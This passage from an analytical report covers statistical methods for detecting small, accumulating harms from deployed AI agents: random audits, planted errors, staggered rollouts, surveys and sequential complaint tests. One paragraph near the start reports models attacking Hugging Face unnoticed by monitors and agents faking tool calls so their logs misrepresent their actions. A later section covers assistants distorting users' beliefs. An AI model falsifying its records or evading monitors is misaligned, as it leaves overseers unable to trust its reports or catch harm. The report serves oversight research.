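In the bottom row, harm doubles while the count stays at 84. A company that tracked only its detections would think nothing had happened.

The company needs separate figures for exposure, coverage and sensitivity, as in the quarterly coverage report, to tell these cases apart. It could then divide the number of detections by all three to get the harm rate, but an error in any of these figures would make the result wrong. If the checks' sensitivity were really 40% instead of 60%, the 84 detections would imply 750 harmful actions instead of 500. A random audit avoids this problem because it measures the harm rate directly.

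Monitoring can also cover nearly all traffic and still miss the part where harm occurs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites an OpenAI figure that less than 0.1% of traffic escapes monitoring. Yet OpenAI's monitoring missed the models' attack on Hugging Face, because the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests involved. The agents also learned to fake their tool calls, so the transcripts no longer matched the agents' actions. Auditors therefore can't rely on the agents' own logs.

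The harm rate can rise even if the agent behaves no worse than before. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) separates how often an agent attempts something outside its limits from how often its surroundings let the attempt succeed. The same distinction applies to the refund agent. If it proposes the wrong amount in 3% of cases and a clerk corrects a third of them, 2% of customers lose money, and that rises to 3% if the clerk stops checking. The corrected refunds are near misses, and counting them would show that the clerk's behavior changed, not the agent's.

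The risk of harm per task also depends on how many attempts an agent gets. In Bouke's model, an agent keeps trying until it completes the task, stops safely, oversteps its limits or runs out of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of completing the task and a 1% chance of overstepping, the agent oversteps in 9.2% of tasks when it has ten attempts and in 16.6% when it has twenty. In this example, doubling the retry limit raises the risk per task by about 80%, although the risk per attempt stays the same. Bouke reviewed 102 published evaluations of agent safety, and none reported everything needed to estimate these rates.

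### Random audits and their sample sizes

In a random audit, reviewers pick sessions at random, whether or not they raised an alert, and work out what should have happened in each. Reviewing only the alerts would miss most of the harmful actions in the million-action example. The company's roughly 1,480 alerts contain 84 of them, and the other 416 are among about 998,500 actions that raised no alert.

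*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes giving auditors wide discretion over what to examine, but recommends choosing some audits at random or by stratified sampling, which draws a set number from each part of the organisation. Otherwise, a change in the failure rate might only reflect a change in what the auditors chose to examine. According to the paper, if 25% of the audited work is faulty, 17 audits a quarter give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure.

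Small harms are usually rare, so finding one can require a large sample. If a fraction *p* of sessions is harmful, the chance of finding none in *n* random sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 1 in 2,000, a 99% chance of finding at least one harmful session requires about 9,200 sessions.

The same formula gives the meaning of a clean audit. If reviewers find no harm in 6,000 sessions, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is the value of *p* for which

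(1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

which is very close to 1 in 2,000. At any higher rate, reviewers would have had at least a 95% chance of finding something. But the limit depends on the reviewers' own accuracy. If they overlook 10% of harms, it rises to about 1 in 1,800.

A clean audit of this size doesn't rule out every loss that could matter. If the company runs a million sessions a quarter, a harm rate just below the audit's upper limit would still mean nearly 500 harmful sessions. The company should decide what loss would be material before choosing the sample size. Suppose it decides that $200,000 a quarter is material and a typical harm costs $40. Losses would reach that level if 1 session in 200 were harmful, and about 600 clean sessions would rule out that rate with 95% confidence. This calculation wouldn't cover a rare error that cost $100,000, which would need a separate search.

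Testing an agent once on each task is a poor substitute for sampling its real work. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an agent did damage in 4 of 32 runs of a change-request task. At that rate, a single run would show no damage seven times out of eight, and a set of eight runs would show none about a third of the time. For tasks with no damage in eight runs, the paper gives an upper limit of 36.9% on the damage rate.

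Measuring a change takes far more data than setting an upper limit. To compare two periods with harm rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of sessions needed in each is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. For a rise from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000,

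*n* = 7.84 × (0.00049975 + 0.000999) / 0.0005² ≈ 47,000

Here is what that means in working time if each review takes five minutes:

| Question | Sessions to review | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| Is the harm rate below 1 in 2,000? | 6,000, with no harm found | 500 hours |
| Has it risen from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000? | 47,000 per period | 3,900 hours per period |
| Have underpayments risen from 2% to 4%? | 1,140 per period | 95 hours per period |
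| Have they risen from 2% to 2.5%? | 13,800 per period | 1,150 hours per period |
| Have they fallen from 2% to 1%? | 2,300 per period | 190 hours per period |

The online shop could easily find out whether its refund errors have doubled. A company with rare harms would need to review 47,000 sessions for each period, which would take two people working full time about a year, and many companies don't have that many sessions. Those companies could pool their results through a regulator or an industry body, provided they all used the same definition of harm.

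Errors can cluster, so a doubling between two quarters may not be a trend. Several quarters of audits would make this easier to judge. The results also need a margin of error, which practitioners seem to neglect. One participant in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues said uncertainty in monitoring was "underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

### Planted errors

A company's ordinary monitoring statistics can't replace planted errors as a measure of sensitivity. Pal and colleagues, who built the guardrail for Uber's agents, track how often it blocks a message and where a trial version disagrees with the live one. They use these figures to find cases worth investigating, but warn that the figures are not error rates. Measuring error rates requires examples with known answers or an independently judged sample.

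If the company has improved its checks and can no longer run the old ones on the same errors, it has to compare results from two separate tests. By the same formula as before, it would then need about 150 planted errors in each test to tell a sensitivity of 60% from one of 75%.

Planted errors can also test premise 5 directly. The shop could copy a year of refunds into a test system, reduce 2% of them by $4 each, and run the copy through its usual dashboards, reconciliations and monthly reports. The staff who read the reports shouldn't know which data are real. If nobody notices the errors in a year's worth of reports, the shop's monitoring would not reveal such a loss. This result would hold even if the real agent never underpaid anyone, so the shop can run the test without first settling premise 4.

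Researchers could take losses that audits have confirmed and check how many appear in public incident databases. Planting invented incidents instead would corrupt the databases.

### Staggered rollouts

To find how much of the $40,000 loss is due to delegation, the shop could introduce the agent in one region at a time, in random order, while clerks continue to handle refunds elsewhere. Suppose audits find these underpayment rates:

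| Region | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, where the agent takes over | 1.0% | 2.2% | +1.2 points |
| South, where clerks continue | 1.0% | 1.4% | +0.4 points |

Something made refunds harder in both regions, perhaps a confusing new returns policy. Subtracting the change in the South leaves an effect of 0.8 percentage points. At 500,000 refunds a year and $4 per error, delegation would cost customers about $16,000 a year. Comparing the North only with its own past would have given $24,000.

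This method assumes that the two regions would have changed by the same amount without the agent. Randomizing the order in which regions get the agent makes that assumption more credible, especially with many regions. The reviewers also have to apply the same test to both kinds of work. The agent's records are fuller, so reviewers who read everything available would probably find more of its mistakes. They should see only the complaint, the order, the policy and the payment, without knowing who handled the case.

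Researchers can sometimes get evidence from past rollouts. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 public software projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, at different times. The study dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor configuration file and compared these projects with 1,380 others that had similar histories but showed no sign of using Cursor.

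After adopting the agent, projects added 28.6% more lines of code on average. Warnings from software that scans code for likely faults rose by 30.3%, and a measure of the code's complexity rose by 41.6%. Because warnings grew about as fast as the amount of new code, the total alone would make it look as if the agent had made quality worse, even though warnings per line changed little. Complexity rose even after He and colleagues accounted for the faster pace of work.

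The study also tested whether the damage compounds. The increase in speed disappeared after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained, and He and colleagues estimate that these slowed later work. This is some of the best available evidence of minor faults accumulating into a larger problem. But a warning isn't a harm in itself. The projects also chose when to adopt Cursor, so they may have been about to change in other ways, and some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools. The adoptions took place between January 2024 and March 2025, when coding agents were much weaker.

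### Surveys of the people affected

Some losses, such as a customer's overdraft fee or the hours a volunteer maintainer spends on worthless submissions, never appear in the deployer's records. Researchers have to ask the people affected, and should choose whom to ask at random instead of waiting for complaints.

People with a grievance may be more likely to answer a survey. Suppose the shop surveys 1,000 refund customers, 20 of whom it underpaid. If 60% of those 20 reply but only 29% of the others do, the underpayment rate among the replies will be about 4%, twice the true rate. The survey would also miss anyone who hadn't noticed the error.

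The shop can avoid both problems by combining the survey with an audit. Suppose an audit identifies 200 underpaid customers, and the shop repays them and asks what happened. If 30 had noticed the missing money and six had complained, customers detected 15% of these harms and reported 3%. Each complaint would correspond to about 33 underpayments. With only six complaints, that multiplier is very uncertain, but using it is better than treating complaints as a count of harms.

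### Sequential tests on reports

Complaints can be useful even when nobody knows the total. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that many individual experiences become meaningful only when combined, but many reporting systems aren't designed to combine them. For example, a customer who gets $4 too little can't tell whether the mistake was isolated or part of a pattern that affects people like her.

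*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for such patterns that compares each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who used the system. The reports must all concern one system, such as a lender's system for deciding loans, so an archive of notable AI accidents wouldn't work.

Suppose customers writing in a second language make up 10% of the shop's refund customers but 25% of those who complain about a refund. They appear 2.5 times as often as expected. The agent may underpay them more often, or they may simply be quicker to complain. Dai and colleagues separate these possibilities with the report-to-incidence ratio, the number of reports divided by the number of harms. If a group's ratio is at most *b* times the average, then

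group's risk relative to the average ≥ over-representation / *b*

If these customers file at most 1.25 times as many complaints per underpayment as the average customer, their risk is at least 2.5 / 1.25 = 2 times the average. The shop can't calculate *b* from the complaints, but it could estimate it by surveying underpaid customers from both groups.

The test is sequential, which means that it updates with each new report instead of waiting for a full year of data. An ordinary test would be unreliable if someone repeated it after every report, because each repetition brings another chance of a false alarm. Dai and colleagues use methods that limit the chance of ever raising one. Their betting method starts with an imaginary stake and bets that the group is over-represented by more than a chosen factor, *β*. Each report multiplies the stake by

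1 + *λ* × (*x* − *β* × group's share of the population)

where *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and *λ* is the size of the bet, which the method adjusts over time.

Suppose *β* is 2, the group makes up 10% of the population and *λ* stays at 0.5. A report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.4, and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. If the group's true over-representation is no more than 2, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 times its starting value is at most 1 in 100. A company testing ten groups could flag any group whose stake reached that level, with at most a 10% chance of ever wrongly flagging any of them. If 20 of the first 40 reports came from the group, its stake would be just over 100 times its starting value.

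Dai and colleagues first applied their methods to reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They took the reports from the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With *β* set to 2, the betting method flagged men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on May 8, after 241 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were most at risk, so the test could have identified the pattern earlier and with less data. However, the researchers already knew which side effect to look for, and they had to estimate how many people in each group had been vaccinated.

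Their other case study used US mortgage applications from 2019, with 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. They looked for groups in which lenders rejected financially healthy applicants unusually often. No real complaints were available, so they simulated reports under different assumptions about who complains. When healthy applicants were the most likely to report and *β* was 1.2, the betting method raised its first alarm after an average of 638 reports, flagging a group with 1.7 times the average risk. With *β* at 1.8, it needed more than 16,000.

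Differences in who reports can mislead the test. When applicants in poor financial health were the most likely to report, one of the faster methods, with *β* at 1.6, flagged groups that were over-represented among the reports but whose average risk of harm was only 1.05 times the norm.

The test's main limitation for small harms by agents is that it measures differences in harm between groups, not total harm. If the agent underpaid every group of customers at the same rate, no group would stand out, however large the loss. During a staggered rollout, though, the shop could compare the agent's customers with the clerks' customers. If the agent handled half of the refunds but drew 80% of the complaints, its complaint rate would be four times the clerks'. Its error rate would also be four times theirs if customers were equally likely to complain about an agent's error and a clerk's. Errors that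 nobody noticed would still be missing from the data.

### Rare harms in 1.5 million chats

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a large audit for subtle harms, though it covers a chatbot rather than agents that issue refunds. It examined 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from December 12 to 19, 2025, for signs that an assistant could leave someone "situationally disempowered", with false beliefs, value judgments that aren't truly their own, or actions that conflict with their values.

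A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from none to severe for three kinds of potential harm: distorting a person's view of reality, making moral judgments for them, and making personal decisions for them. For moderate and severe cases, it also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user sending a message Claude had drafted and later regretting it.

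| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort reality | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Evidence of actual reality distortion | 0.048% (95% interval 0.045–0.052%) |
| Evidence of actions the user's values didn't support | 0.018% (0.016–0.021%) |
| Evidence of distorted value judgments | None found |

The 0.048% rate is close to the 1 in 2,000 used in the examples above. At that rate, the 20,000-action audit described earlier would find about ten cases and leave a wide margin of error. Sharma and colleagues had about 720 cases, so their margin of error is only about 7% of the estimate in either direction.

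That margin covers chance variation in the sample but not mistakes by the models that rated it. In validation tests, the screening model kept almost 90% of the conversations that showed moderate or severe potential for harm or a related risk factor. If it also dropped 10% of the reality distortions, the true rate would be about 0.053%, already outside the published interval. False alarms could affect the rate more. If the process wrongly identified distortion in one of every 5,000 harmless conversations, those errors would account for about 300 of the 720 cases. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts a "moderate" case rated "severe" as agreement. They also warn against treating the rates as precise.

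Other biases push the estimate down. The study could detect actual harm only if the user revealed it in the same conversation, so Sharma and colleagues consider their figures a probable lower bound. The potential for harm also varied widely by topic. It was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

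Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations long enough to track trends, so Sharma and colleagues instead analysed more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Signs of actual harm also rose that summer, then fell towards the end of the period.

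The rise could have causes other than more harmful conversations. People may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. A better model could also raise the worrying share by reducing other complaints. If 1,000 ratings include 500 complaints about the model's basic mistakes and 20 worrying conversations, cutting those complaints to 100 leaves 600 ratings and raises the worrying share from 2% to 3.3%, with no additional cases. Sharma and colleagues could not determine the cause, but they ruled out a shift towards riskier subjects as the whole explanation, because the rate also rose within those subjects.

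Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received more positive ratings than average, and so did those with evidence of actual reality distortion. This supports the concern behind premise 5. A company that relied on user ratings would be misled, as the shop was when the underpaid customer gave it five stars. But the study also shows that a provider can find rare, subtle harms in data it already holds.

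We can't tell from the results how often agents cause small harms. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations one at a time and usually couldn't see what users did afterwards. They had no comparison group of people who took the same problems to a friend or a search engine. Other companies' figures may not be comparable. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic's similar figure of 0.076% is a share of conversations, not users, and measures something different.

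### Results that would settle each premise

The pattern as a whole would be in serious doubt if the loss per unit of work fell while independently audited coverage stayed the same. Suppose the shop's agent handles 500,000 refunds in the first year and costs customers an average of eight cents on each, for a total of $40,000. By the third year, random audits find that the average has fallen to two cents. If the number of refunds has doubled to one million, the total loss has halved to $20,000. If it has grown to 2.5 million, the total has risen to $50,000 despite the lower loss per refund. Refuting the pattern therefore also requires the total to fall, or to stay below the amount the proponent agreed in advance would be material.

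A good result at one shop wouldn't refute the claim for all companies, particularly if only well-run companies volunteered for audits. A regulator could choose companies at random and search their payment records for agents missing from the official list. It would also need evidence about harms without a price, such as lost skills and overworked volunteers, because a falling dollar total wouldn't include them.

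| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Organisations are delegating more consequential work** | Agents complete more payments, deletions and other consequential actions at the later of two dates | These actions stay level or fall, or growth is confined to drafts that people approve | Deployers; payment companies and other tool providers, if agents identify themselves |
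| **2. The share people can see and explain is not keeping pace** | Audited coverage, or the share of sampled failures with a tested cause, falls between two dates | Both shares hold steady or rise as agents do more | Deployers; outside auditors with access |
| **3. Some harms are too small to trigger a report or investigation** | Random audits or surveys find real losses below the thresholds that apply | Large audits find almost none, or existing rules already catch those they find | Deployers; customers and others affected |
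| **4. Together they cause a material or lasting loss** | The audited loss exceeds a sum fixed in advance and is larger than under human-run work, or rising strain from agents drives away maintainers or erodes skills | The upper limit on the total is below that sum, human-run work does as much harm, or people correct the losses before they build up | Deployers; suppliers and regulators for losses across companies; the people affected |
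| **5. Present monitoring and incident data would not reveal this** | Existing reports miss a planted pattern of small losses, or an audit finds a material loss that alerts, complaints and databases all missed | Routine monitoring finds the planted pattern, or had already found most of the loss | Deployers; database editors; auditors |
| **The whole pattern** | One set of audits confirms all five premises for the same work and period | Loss per unit of work and total loss both fall at randomly chosen companies, under stable, audited coverage and with no sign of lasting damage | Regulators or independent researchers with access to many deployers |
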